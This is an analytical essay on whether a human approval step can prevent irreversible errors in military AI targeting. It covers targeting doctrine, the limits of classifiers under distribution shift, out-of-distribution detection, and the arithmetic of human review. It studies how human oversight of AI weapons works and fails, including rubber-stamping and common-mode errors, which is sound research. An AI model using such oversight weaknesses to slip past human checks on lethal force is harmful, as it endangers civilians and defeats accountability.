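# Can a human in the decision loop prevent irrecoverable failures in military AI?

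## The claim and the terms it uses

In military usage, a "human in the loop" is a person whose approval a system needs before it can use force. *The End of the Loop* (2026), by the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli, traces the phrase to a 1965 NASA review of artificial intelligence that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Officials now use it mostly to promise that a human will be involved. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on American defenses against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop." A 2024 White House framework barred federal agencies from using AI to remove the human from decisions on nuclear weapons. In July 2026 lawmakers from both American parties proposed a law that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled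 weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

The claim is that a person at the point of decision will stop irreversible errors, because people can reassess a situation when the facts that matter are uncertain. AI systems, on this view, are fast and often accurate but cannot do this. Reassessing means revising a judgment, including the list of possible explanations, when evidence is missing, conflicting or new.

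People make the claim about two kinds of technology. A decision-support system is software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions but does not itself use force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

### From detection to strike

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the claim looks very plausible. An AI system ranks possible targets by how closely they resemble targets from earlier conflicts, and it assigns high confidence to a site whose features match the old pattern of hostile activity. But the site has taken on a civilian logistics role since the system was trained. It could be, for example, a former arms depot that now stores food.

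Under American procedure, many people would be involved before the warehouse was bombed. *JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, lays out the steps. A sensor, an analyst or a piece of software first detects the building in a mass of data. Analysts then nominate it as a possible target, open an electronic folder on it and try to identify it, which means establishing where it is and what it is for.

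Target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, may come next. The manual makes vetting optional, and the commander asks for it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterization or may have both civilian and military uses, since vetting every target would overload the intelligence agencies. The agencies' answers do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. A board then validates the target, confirming that it fits the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, which they are supposed to update continuously.

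Specialists match a weapon to the warehouse and estimate the harm to bystanders. The warehouse then goes to the joint force commander as one entry on a prioritized list, which the commander approves, rejects or changes. A unit then receives orders for the strike. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the unit's planners should check the coordinates and other data they receive. A crew then carries out the strike.

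This is deliberate targeting, in which staff normally plan 72 to 96 hours ahead. A target that turns up during operations goes through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect something, confirm its identity and location, and keep it in view. Staff validate it, choose a weapon and get a decision on whether to engage. The order then goes out, and someone checks the result. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete the whole sequence, with a much shorter approval process.

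The mistake about the warehouse is made at identification, well before anyone approves anything. Everyone after that works from the folder. Unless somebody vets the intelligence or happens to know about the food, people can carry out every later check as the manual prescribes and the bomb will still hit the wrong building.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual three-way distinction comes from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, which DiNapoli quotes. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves that action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and engages targets and nobody is in a position to intervene.

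An important difference between the two arrangements is what happens when the person does nothing. If the officer reviewing the warehouse is in the loop and freezes or is busy, no strike takes place. If the same officer is on the loop, the strike goes ahead. Overload and doubt can therefore lead to missed valid targets in the first case and wrongful strikes in the second. Some commanders have still wanted to move people from in the loop to on the loop. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the head of North American air defense, told senators in 2020 that the military had to get from "in" to "on" so that it could decide "at the speed of relevance."

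A decision-support system has a person in the loop almost by definition, because the software cannot release a weapon. We can infer very little from that person's presence alone about how closely anyone examined the recommendation.

The labels also depend on which process one counts as the loop. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a safe distance. Similarly, an officer who orders an armed drone on a mission and leaves the rest to its software has approved the mission, but the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. Official definitions do not settle every such case.

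### Failures that nobody can undo

An irrecoverable failure is an error whose harm cannot be undone once the action is taken. For example, if a database wrongly lists a warehouse as a target, an analyst can correct the entry in a minute, until a strike on the warehouse makes the error permanent.

Such failures range from one mistaken engagement of a single building, vehicle or patrol to the use of a nuclear weapon. A flawed model can repeat a mistaken engagement at every site that fits the same pattern, and the total may grow large before anyone notices. Larger errors can draw states into a wider conflict. The strategic-studies scholar James Johnson (2022) warns in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that an algorithm's false alarm in an unfamiliar domain could set off a spiral of escalation. For nuclear weapons, the 2024 White House rule covered actions critical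 to "informing" the President's decision as well as those that execute it, so it also applied to the warning and analysis that come before an order.

Failing to act can be as irreversible as acting. A ship's crew that holds fire against a real incoming missile may lose the ship. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders facing a time-sensitive target to balance the risk to civilians against "the danger of not engaging" it, and the July 2026 bill would exempt missile defense altogether. An in-the-loop system holds fire until a person approves, which is cautious only where waiting is safe. During a missile attack, holding fire by default leads to the catastrophe.

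### Four premises

The claim breaks into parts that can be tested separately:

1. Current machines cannot reassess a situation when key variables are uncertain.
2. People can.
3. A person in the loop has the time, the information and the authority to do it.
4. So the person prevents the irrecoverable failure.

The first premise is the reason for wanting a person in the decision loop at all. Its technical basis is roughly that a trained model returns the most probable answer given its past data, even when it has no relevant data. Theory and controlled tests that give AI systems incomplete or changing evidence both bear on this premise. Because the premise is about current machines, a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

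The second premise does not follow from the first, because machines and people might both be bad at reassessment. Evidence on it has to come from experiments with people and from the record of operators who faced ambiguous alarms.

The third premise is about particular jobs, and the evidence for it comes from official rules, fielded systems and the pace of real operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, publicized a coalition letter to Congress in June 2026 that states the condition well: a human operator must approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment." Any one of these requirements can fail even when the others are met.

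The obvious worry is that human reviewers may have too little time. Just Security quotes a sworn Pentagon declaration that a US targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, helped deliver munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours during the 2026 war with Iran. That is about one target every three minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so we can't tell from this figure how long any one reviewer had, but it shows how much there was to review. The pressure for speed is also deliberate. In Senate testimony reported by Good Morning America (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage.

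A lack of independent information is a subtler problem. Breaking Defense (2018), in an article on the views of Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, pointed out that people who get all their data from the machine are "not really an independent check" on it. The sponsors of the July 2026 bill seem to have had this in mind, since it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. A person with the right information may still lack authority. For example, an intelligence analyst may know that the warehouse holds food but have no power to stop the strike.

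The fourth premise does not quite follow from the first three. A person who *can* catch an error may still approve it, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, is a specific reason to expect this. The word "prevents" also doesn't specify how many failures are stopped. Catching nine wrong strikes in ten is a much stronger safeguard than catching one in ten, but a reviewer who stops many wrong strikes may also stop many correct interceptions. Evidence on this step comes from experiments on people who receive machine advice, simple calculations of how much error an approval stage can remove, and investigations of real strikes, such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

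There would still be a case for a person in the loop if the first premise were false. Stadelmann and colleagues stress that AI systems and people make different kinds of mistakes. A second checker that misses different errors can be worth having even when the first is better on average.

### Supporters and critics

Johnson offers the fullest academic defense of the first two premises. He starts from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making by the American military theorist John Boyd. He emphasizes the "orient" step, in which a commander interprets sensor data in light of experience, culture and unfolding circumstances. He argues that machine predictions get worse where data are sparse or an enemy has manipulated them, and that nuclear war is the extreme case because there is so little data to train on. People can reason abductively, inferring the best explanation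 for what they see, including one they had not considered before.

Johnson's case rests mainly on military theory rather than on a direct comparison of commanders and machines, and his claims about people are modest. He says that their mental shortcuts produce biases and blind spots, and that they have "a sporting chance" in the chaos of war. He also accepts that stress and time pressure make people more likely to defer to a machine. His argument therefore supports premises 1 and 2 but gives reasons to doubt premise 3. He concludes that human involvement matters all along the chain of command, not only at final approval.

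Serving and former officers often defend the claim by appealing to human judgment. British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, quoted by DiNapoli, said that the military cannot take "those who wrestle with ambiguity" out of the loop. Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that "AI computes; it does not judge," and that more data will not change this in close ground combat, though autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The think tank CEPA has published a similar view, that data are absent or unreliable in the early stages of a novel situation and AI cannot replace the human decision.

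Ramos wants a person to make the final call, though his own experience complicates that position. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, he authorized fire on a location that radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all indicated. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Because every input agreed, he had little reason to reassess, and he thinks that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome.

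At least one AI developer has backed the first premise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and could not be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment that trained troops do. He added that the weapons might yet prove critical to national defense. His judgment concerns the technology of February 2026, and he does not present the limit as permanent.

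Critics mostly dispute premises 3 and 4. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the U.S. Digital Service, wrote in Military Times in March 2026 that it is "a design failure" to give a person nothing to do except sign off on what the machine proposes. People in that position stop paying attention, and their skills decay. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, whose operators had to confirm each treatment. The machine stopped so often, with such poorly explained error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to proceed. Six patients received overdoses and three died. The operators had the authority to stop but almost no usable information, so the case is stronger evidence against uninformed approval than against human review in general. Witnesses at a congressional hearing that September also warned that human approval may not be enough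 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Michael Santoro, a management professor, also challenges the second premise in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute. In his example, soldiers have a report that links a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. If the cues that would guide a soldier's judgment are systematic, he argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, he asks why a tired operator under extreme time pressure would do better. This is a strong reply to the claim that novelty automatically favors people. It is weaker when the person knows something the system does not, such as having seen the food go into the warehouse, and Santoro himself directs it at an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses."

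In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (War Room, 2024; rerun September 2026), Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, set out what they take to be the US military's reasoning: people have abilities that machines "cannot and will not replicate," and machines have abilities that people lack, so the two together will outperform either alone. Hill and Gerras grant the human advantage for the sake of argument but reject the conclusion. They expect decisions in a fast war to pile up in front of the human, who will clear the backlog by bundling many recommendations into one approval, deferring to the machine, or changing its settings without permission. Bundling turns a human in the loop into a human on the loop, even if the official label stays the same.

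Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds that human control is sometimes the more dangerous option. For example, US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. But catapult launches are among the most regular events in military aviation, so the example does not weaken the first premise, which concerns uncertain situations.

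These critics disagree on a remedy. Hill and Gerras think lethal systems without human intervention are probably inevitable, but do not welcome them. Santoro wants people to set the acceptable balance of errors in advance and then watch for systemic breakdown, while Kahn favors testing, doctrine and training. DiNapoli would drop the loop vocabulary and require "meaningful human control" from a system's development through its use. That standard would cover the identification of the warehouse as well as the final approval.

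## Why reassessing an uncertain situation is hard for a machine

The theoretical case for the first premise begins with how engineers build most current AI systems. Stadelmann and colleagues describe machine learning as function approximation. An engineer chooses a flexible function, usually a neural network, and collects examples that pair an input x with a correct output y. For a system that recognizes buildings, x might be the pixel values of a satellite photograph and y the label "barracks." A training program then adjusts the function's numerical parameters until its outputs closely match the correct ones in the examples.

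A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. These probabilities have to add up to 100% over the labels the engineer chose. If the only labels are "barracks" and "depot" and the photograph is of a ferry, the classifier still divides 100% between them.

Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the risk with a curve fitted through eleven points from a parabola. Where the points are close together, the curve follows the parabola well. In the gap between two distant points, the data barely constrain the curve, so it can be far from the parabola. It still has a value everywhere in the gap, with nothing to indicate that the value is a guess.

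### When the situation differs from the training data

Engineers use the term "distribution shift" when the situations a model meets in use differ from its training data. The arms depot that now stores food is one example. A new sensor, a different climate or, in war, the enemy can also cause such a shift. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that if AI gets good at solving a given problem, a clever opponent will try to change the problem.

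This worry is older than modern machine learning. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile defense program. As Lindsay recounts in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Parnas objected that programmers cannot write fire-control software without assuming certain characteristics of the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy could change some of those characteristics on the day of battle. A trained model's assumptions come from data rather than a programmer, but they can become outdated in the same way.

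Most deployed models also cannot correct themselves in use. Developers train a model until it fits well enough, fix its parameters and deploy it. Stadelmann and colleagues know of no deployed system that keeps learning afterwards. So if analysts reject the warehouse as a target on Monday, the model will rank a similar warehouse just as highly on Tuesday unless somebody has retrained it. Armed forces may prefer this, since nobody will have tested a model that has changed in the field.

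*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of network becomes more confident as its inputs get stranger. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region the score for every label is a linear function of the input. An input moved further and further from the origin in a fixed direction eventually stays in a single region. From then on, the scores change in proportion to the distance and the gaps between them widen without limit, so the network's confidence in the highest-scoring label rises.

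The network's last step turns those gaps into probabilities. With two labels, a gap of 1 gives the leading label a probability of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. So confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as the input moves away from the training data.

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image therefore cannot be infinitely far from the training data. They also showed that a different design, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to all labels when an input is far from the training data. When they trained ordinary networks to spread their probabilities evenly on noise images, confidence also dropped on unrelated real images. Overconfidence far from the training data is therefore a common fault of particular designs and training methods,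 and engineers can reduce it.

### The missing hospital

The problem is harder when the correct explanation is not among those the system can consider. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) separates three kinds of uncertainty in automated driving, using the example of a universe with two planets. If a model gives only the odds of finding a planet in some region, the uncertainty that remains is random variation, or noise. If the model is based on too few observations, more observations would reduce the uncertainty. But if there is a third planet that nobody has noticed, the model is wrong about what exists, and its predictions will fail in ways that it gives no odds for.

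When a system identifies a building from a photograph, haze in the image is noise. If the training set contained few desert barracks, the system has a gap in its training, and more photographs of them would help. If the building is a hospital and the system has no label for hospitals, the correct explanation is missing from its list.

Engineers call the first two aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and the line between them depends partly on where the modeler stops refining the model. The missing explanation has several names, including ontological uncertainty. It matters most for the first premise because the usual measures of error do not capture it. According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026), whatever lies outside the chosen set of possibilities "does not appear at all," so it does not widen the error bars.

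In an invented example of how badly this can go, a system allows only two explanations for a site, barracks or depot, and gives each a starting probability of 50%. Sensors then pick up ambulances and daytime crowds. The chance of seeing this evidence, called its likelihood, is 0.02 if the site is a barracks and 0.001 if it is a depot. To update, the system multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The table also shows the result if the list includes a hospital, with a starting probability of 5% and a likelihood of 0.6.

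| Explanation | Likelihood of the evidence | Two explanations: before → after | Three explanations: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barracks | 0.02 | 50% → 95% | 47.5% → 24% |
| Depot | 0.001 | 50% → 5% | 47.5% → 1% |
| Hospital | 0.6 | not on the list | 5% → 75% |

The two-explanation system correctly calculates that a barracks is a much better explanation than a depot. But both are military targets, so the system puts the chance that the site is military at 100% before it receives any evidence, and nothing the sensors detect can lower that figure.

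More evidence makes the problem worse. Suppose a second day of watching independently yields the same observations. The two-explanation system goes from 95% to 99.8% for barracks, while the system with a hospital on its list goes to 99% for hospital. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain that when the truth is not among the hypotheses, updating generally concentrates belief on the closest available approximation, which may still be far from the truth. A commander who delays the strike to gather more data would end up more confident in the wrong answer.

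The hospital's starting probability matters much less than whether it is on the list. If it started at 1% instead of 5%, its probability would still rise to 37%, which ought to be enough to stop a strike.

The first system did have a clue. The total probability of the evidence under its two explanations is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 1%. If every site were a barracks or a depot, only about one in 95 would look like this. The reported 95% doesn't reflect how unusual the evidence is, because it depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. Likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.04 would also give 95%, but the evidence would then be quite ordinary, with a total probability of 42%.

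Gelman and Shalizi recommend roughly this kind of check. The analyst simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. If the real data look extreme by comparison, that is evidence against the model, even if nobody has a better one yet. Their historical example is from around 1900, when physicists could tell that something was wrong with Newtonian physics before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

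This check is more complicated in practice than in the example. Any observation detailed enough to include where each truck is parked is improbable, so the check has to compare the probability of the evidence with the probabilities the model usually assigns to observations. A classifier that estimates only p(y|x) never computes the probability of the evidence, so engineers would have to build a second model to estimate it. The check would also raise false alarms, because about 105 of 10,000 real barracks or depots would look this odd.

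Adding a "none of the above" label does not easily solve the problem either, because the system must then estimate how likely the evidence would be if none of the other labels were correct. If the new label starts at a probability of 5%, a likelihood of 0.6 raises it to 75%, while a likelihood of 0.01 leaves it at about 5%. Either likelihood would be hard to justify, since the label covers hospitals, schools, refugee shelters and things nobody has thought of.

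People have the same problem. An officer who reasons carefully from the same evidence but never thinks of a hospital also arrives at 95% for barracks. Fauriat argues that no reasoner can fully check its own list of possibilities from the inside. The CEPA article by two decision-support consultants gives an example. In 2014, US Central Command believed that Iraqi forces would repel a few thousand Islamic State fighters. But its data counted "ghost soldiers," men who gave up half their pay in return for never reporting for duty, and Mosul fell. The consultants argue that AI could not have prevented the disaster. They are probably right, but trained people with the same data did not prevent it either.

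If people have an advantage here, it is that their lists of possibilities are longer and easier to extend. Most adults have been inside a hospital and can connect ambulances with one without special training. Once somebody has thought of the hospital, probability theory can still guide the revision. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019) extends the standard updating rule to people who learn of a possibility they had not considered. The example above similarly keeps the barracks and the depot equally likely when the hospital is added to the list.

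### Can software signal that it is out of its depth?

The simplest safeguard is to send a case to a person when the model's own confidence score is low. Engineers can improve that score through calibration, which adjusts it so that answers given at 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. But they measure calibration on test data, which usually resemble the training data. A system could be perfectly calibrated on thousands of barracks and depots and still classify a hospital as barracks with 95% confidence.

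An ensemble is a group of separately trained models. If they disagree about an input, they probably had too little relevant training data, so ensembles are useful for finding gaps in training. They offer less protection when the correct explanation is not among the options the models consider. For example, ten models that can only choose between barracks and depot may well agree on barracks when the building is neither.

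Other methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. Some measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation, and others treat an uncertain prediction as a sign of unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but argue that they rest on a mistake. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate the two. It doesn't need to learn what separates either from an airplane, so an airplane that happens to share those features may be confidently labeled a cat or a dog.

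In one demonstration, researchers trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance-based method scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also trained a detector on both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, an advantage no fielded system has. Even that detector could not cleanly separate the two in the harder cases, because the network had never learned the features that distinguish them. A classifier trained on barracks and depots could easily have the same trouble with a hospital.

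Another proposal is to add a class for everything unfamiliar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that such a class prevents the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues found. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an "unseen" class does not solve the detection problem, and nor do ensembles, larger models or more data. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns inputs very far from the training data, whereas an unfamiliar object can closely resemble a familiar one, as a hospital seen from above resembles a barracks.

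Engineers can adapt the low-probability warning from the hospital example to images by training a model of what familiar images look like and flagging any image that seems improbable. But Li and colleagues cite several findings that such models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. The warning works with two hypotheses and a few clues but is much less dependable with millions of pixels.

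Some methods offer formal guarantees, such as conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, for example 95% of the time. Fauriat points out that the guarantee holds only if conditions in use resemble those in the calibration data. For the hospital, the method might return "barracks" alone or the pair "barracks" and "depot," and either answer would be wrong.

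These signals are useful only if the system responds to them, usually by abstaining. CEPA's contributors write that an AI-driven vehicle facing something unexpected may freeze, or may carry on because it detects nothing unusual, and they call both responses dangerous. For decision-support software, though, abstaining does little harm if an analyst has time to look at the site. It does far more harm in missile defense, or aboard a drone that has lost its radio link. Abstaining also does nothing about inputs that the model labels wrongly with high confidence, which matter most here.

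Stadelmann and colleagues add that methods for estimating uncertainty often need a lot of computing power and specialist skill, and that many commercial systems leave them out. They also note that a detector of unusual events can fail without any sign that it has failed. If it flags only sharp departures from normal, it will miss a slow change in how people move around a site, even one that an experienced analyst might find worrying. Still, these methods catch some unfamiliar inputs, and a military that buys a classifier without any of them is accepting avoidable errors.

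### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay make a different argument for keeping people involved. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, which includes classifying an image as well as forecasting. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In Lindsay's example, a forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it.

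Machine learning has made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to make judgment more valuable because the two are used together. They think automation works best with plentiful data and clear goals, as in logistics. People have the advantage when data is poor and goals are contested, as in strategy and command. People and machines should work together when data is plentiful but goals are difficult, as in intelligence and planning. They call the combination of poor data and a clear goal "automation risk," and their example is targeting error.

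"Is this building a hospital?" is a question of prediction in their sense, so the need for human judgment does not by itself show that machines will answer it badly. The other half of their argument, about data, supports the first premise. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* puts the point most clearly when it says that combat is more than risky because "we do not always know what variables matter," which means that any list of them may be incomplete. Another of the conditions for successful automation that Lindsay reviews is that the thing a model learns should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, it will undermine that condition.

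Some judgments can be made in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people can automate an action if they can specify precisely when to take it. Suppose a commander considers striking a hospital 100 times as bad as leaving a barracks alone. Software could then recommend a strike only when the site is at least 100 times as likely to be a barracks as a hospital. If hospital is on the list of possible explanations, the site easily fails that test. If the list contains only barracks and depot, the software can't apply the test, because nobody has specified how bad striking a hospital would be. Leaving out an explanation therefore undermines the judgment as well as the prediction.

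Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, likewise concludes that AI cannot be relied on for judgment and will not end strategic surprise. Brenner's reasons include unavailable data, deception by an adversary's AI, misunderstood information, and politicized intelligence. The last two are mostly human failings that a person in the loop might share.

### The "orient" step

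In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson discusses where the list of explanations comes from. In Boyd's loop, orientation feeds back into the other steps, including observation, so it affects what a commander looks for. An officer who begins to suspect a hospital will ask whether the ambulances arrive full or empty. The answer may change the officer's view of the whole site and prompt further questions.

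Johnson argues that a fixed algorithm, cut off from the wider political and military situation, has no equivalent of the human ability to reassess an uncertain situation. People have to notice when circumstances have changed enough that the system needs different data or a different task. Johnson regards problems such as erratic behavior in novel situations as structural flaws that engineers cannot patch like bugs.

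Goldfarb and Lindsay divide the same loop differently. They equate "orient" with prediction, which machine learning is taking over, and place the human contribution mainly at "decide." Johnson considers orientation the part that machines handle worst. They disagree partly because "orient" has two meanings. It can mean recognizing which of several known situations one is in, which a classifier can do, or working out what the possible situations are, which a classifier with fixed labels cannot do.

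Boyd's loop is a weak basis for a claim about what machines can never do. Johnson reports the criticism that it is vague, hard to falsify and lacks empirical support, but defends it as a helpful analogy. The analogy also gives a reason to doubt human judgment. If orientation affects what people observe, an officer who already believes that the site is a barracks may see the crowds as soldiers.

The more testable part of Johnson's case is the claim that people can reason abductively and machines cannot. This was a fair description of classifiers, but it is much harder to defend for general models.

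### Language models that propose explanations and look for evidence

A large language model learns to predict text, and it can name anything it can describe. When asked what might explain ambulances and daytime crowds, a current model can propose a hospital even if nobody listed that as a possible answer. If developers connect the model to search tools and databases, it becomes an agent that can also look for evidence, for example by requesting a newer photograph or checking the no-strike list. These abilities remove the strongest theoretical reason for thinking a machine *cannot* reassess.

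*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that the updating rule alone cannot supply new hypotheses, but that a larger system built around the rule may be able to construct them. In such a system, a language model could propose hypotheses for other software to evaluate.

The theorem about ReLU networks does not cover modern language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. These models' parameters are usually fixed after training, as Stadelmann and colleagues say, but their answers still depend on the text they are given. If an analyst adds a report that the warehouse now stores food, the model can take it into account immediately. The correction lasts only as long as the report stays in the model's input or in notes that the agent consults, so it is less durable than retraining.

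Models still tend to follow familiar patterns. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a "reasoning" model that was given a riddle in which a surgeon, whom the text identifies as the boy's father, says that he cannot operate on his son. Asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, the model answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the right answer to a similar riddle that is common on the internet. This is one anecdote about one model, but a model could make the same error about an old depot that looks like many other old depots.

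Producing one good explanation is also easier than producing all of them. *HypoSpace* (2025) separates three measures: whether a model's proposed explanations fit the evidence, whether they differ from one another, and how much of the full set of possible explanations they cover. Three rewordings of "barracks" could do well on the first measure and badly on the other two. Only experiments can show how well current models perform.

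An agent also has to recognize when to look further. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that dividing uncertainty into noise and knowledge gaps does not suit systems that interact with users, and that researchers should study how agents detect, handle and communicate uncertainty. Sometimes the user has left something out, and the best response is to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews methods that prompt an agent to ask for clarification, including some that call in a person when uncertainty is high. It also notes that agents tend to be systematically overconfident, so an agent that is 95% sure a building is a barracks may never ask the question that would have revealed it to be a hospital.

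The theoretical case is strong for a fixed image classifier, which is probably what a small drone or a guided munition would carry, since the software has to run quickly on limited hardware. For a general model working as an agent, the argument gives reasons to expect errors but does not show that the model cannot reassess. Much also depends on the surrounding software. If a targeting program gives a general model a photograph and a form with only two boxes, barracks and depot, the model cannot report that the building is a hospital. A human analyst would have the same problem unless the form had space for another answer.

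## How much an approval step can prevent: the arithmetic

A system that is usually right is still very likely to make a mistake if it makes enough decisions. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a classifier that inspects large items using up to 30 images of each. If it is right about 95% of images, the chance that it gets at least one of 30 wrong is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%. The chance of at least one error grows in the same way as a list of targets gets longer. An approval step lets a person try to stop each error before it does harm.

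Suppose that a system proposes N targets and that a share p of them are wrong. A human reviewer has a catch rate of c, which is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer detects and stops. The expected number of wrong strikes is then

N × p × (1 − c)

and, if the errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrong strike is

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^N.

If a system proposes 1,000 targets with an error rate of 1%, and a human reviewer catches 90% of the errors, then on average the system makes ten errors, the reviewer stops nine, and one wrong strike goes ahead. (These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the worked examples below.) The chance of at least one wrong strike is 63%. To get that chance below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.5% of errors.

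Stopping nine out of ten wrong strikes is a very large benefit, but a government that promised no irrecoverable failures would probably break that promise within 1,000 targets.

The catch rate also leaves out valid targets that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejected every target would catch every error. If the reviewer in the example rejects 5% of valid targets, the review stops about 50 valid strikes along with nine wrong ones.

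### Errors that the reviewer cannot see

The formulas treat the person and the machine as independent checks, but they aren't independent if both rely on the same faulty data. Suppose an old database entry lists the food warehouse as an arms depot. The machine proposes the warehouse because of that entry, and a reviewer who checks the proposal against the same database finds a match. Something like this seems to have happened before the 2026 strike on the school in Minab.

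If five of the ten errors are invisible in this way and the reviewer catches 90% of the other five, 5.5 wrong strikes go ahead on average. The table compares this case with others, all for 1,000 targets of which 1% are wrong.

| Review | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | over 99.9% |
| All errors visible; reviewer catches 90% | 1 | 63% |
| Half visible; reviewer catches 90% of those | 5.5 | 99.6% |
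| Half visible; reviewer catches all of those | 5 | 99.3% |
| Half visible; two independent reviewers each catch 90% of those | 5.05 | 99.4% |
| Three-quarters visible; reviewer catches 90% of those | 3.25 | 96% |

When half the errors are invisible, even a perfect reviewer lets five wrong strikes through. Adding a second reviewer who works from the same data prevents only 0.45 more wrong strikes than the first does alone. Giving the first reviewer a separate source that exposes half of the invisible errors prevents 2.25 more, five times as many. This is a good argument for the rule in the July 2026 bill that commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, although the source only helps if it doesn't use the same outdated database.

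Safety engineers call it a "common-mode failure" when a single cause defeats several safeguards that looked independent. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had grid power and 13 backup generators. In 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid power, and the tsunami it caused flooded 12 of the generators.

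Backups can also encourage people to take more risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly because managers trusted a second seal to hold if the first failed, but both failed. An officer who knows that somebody will review every target may likewise be more willing to propose doubtful ones.

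The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued that more guards don't necessarily make a nuclear facility safer. He warned of common-mode errors, overconfidence, and shirking, in which each guard relies on the others. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode errors. In the targeting example, if two reviewers each relax until they catch only 68% of visible errors, together they catch 90%, the same as one careful reviewer alone. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that such arguments don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding people. Two reviewers who stay careful catch 99% of visible errors.

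### Time per target

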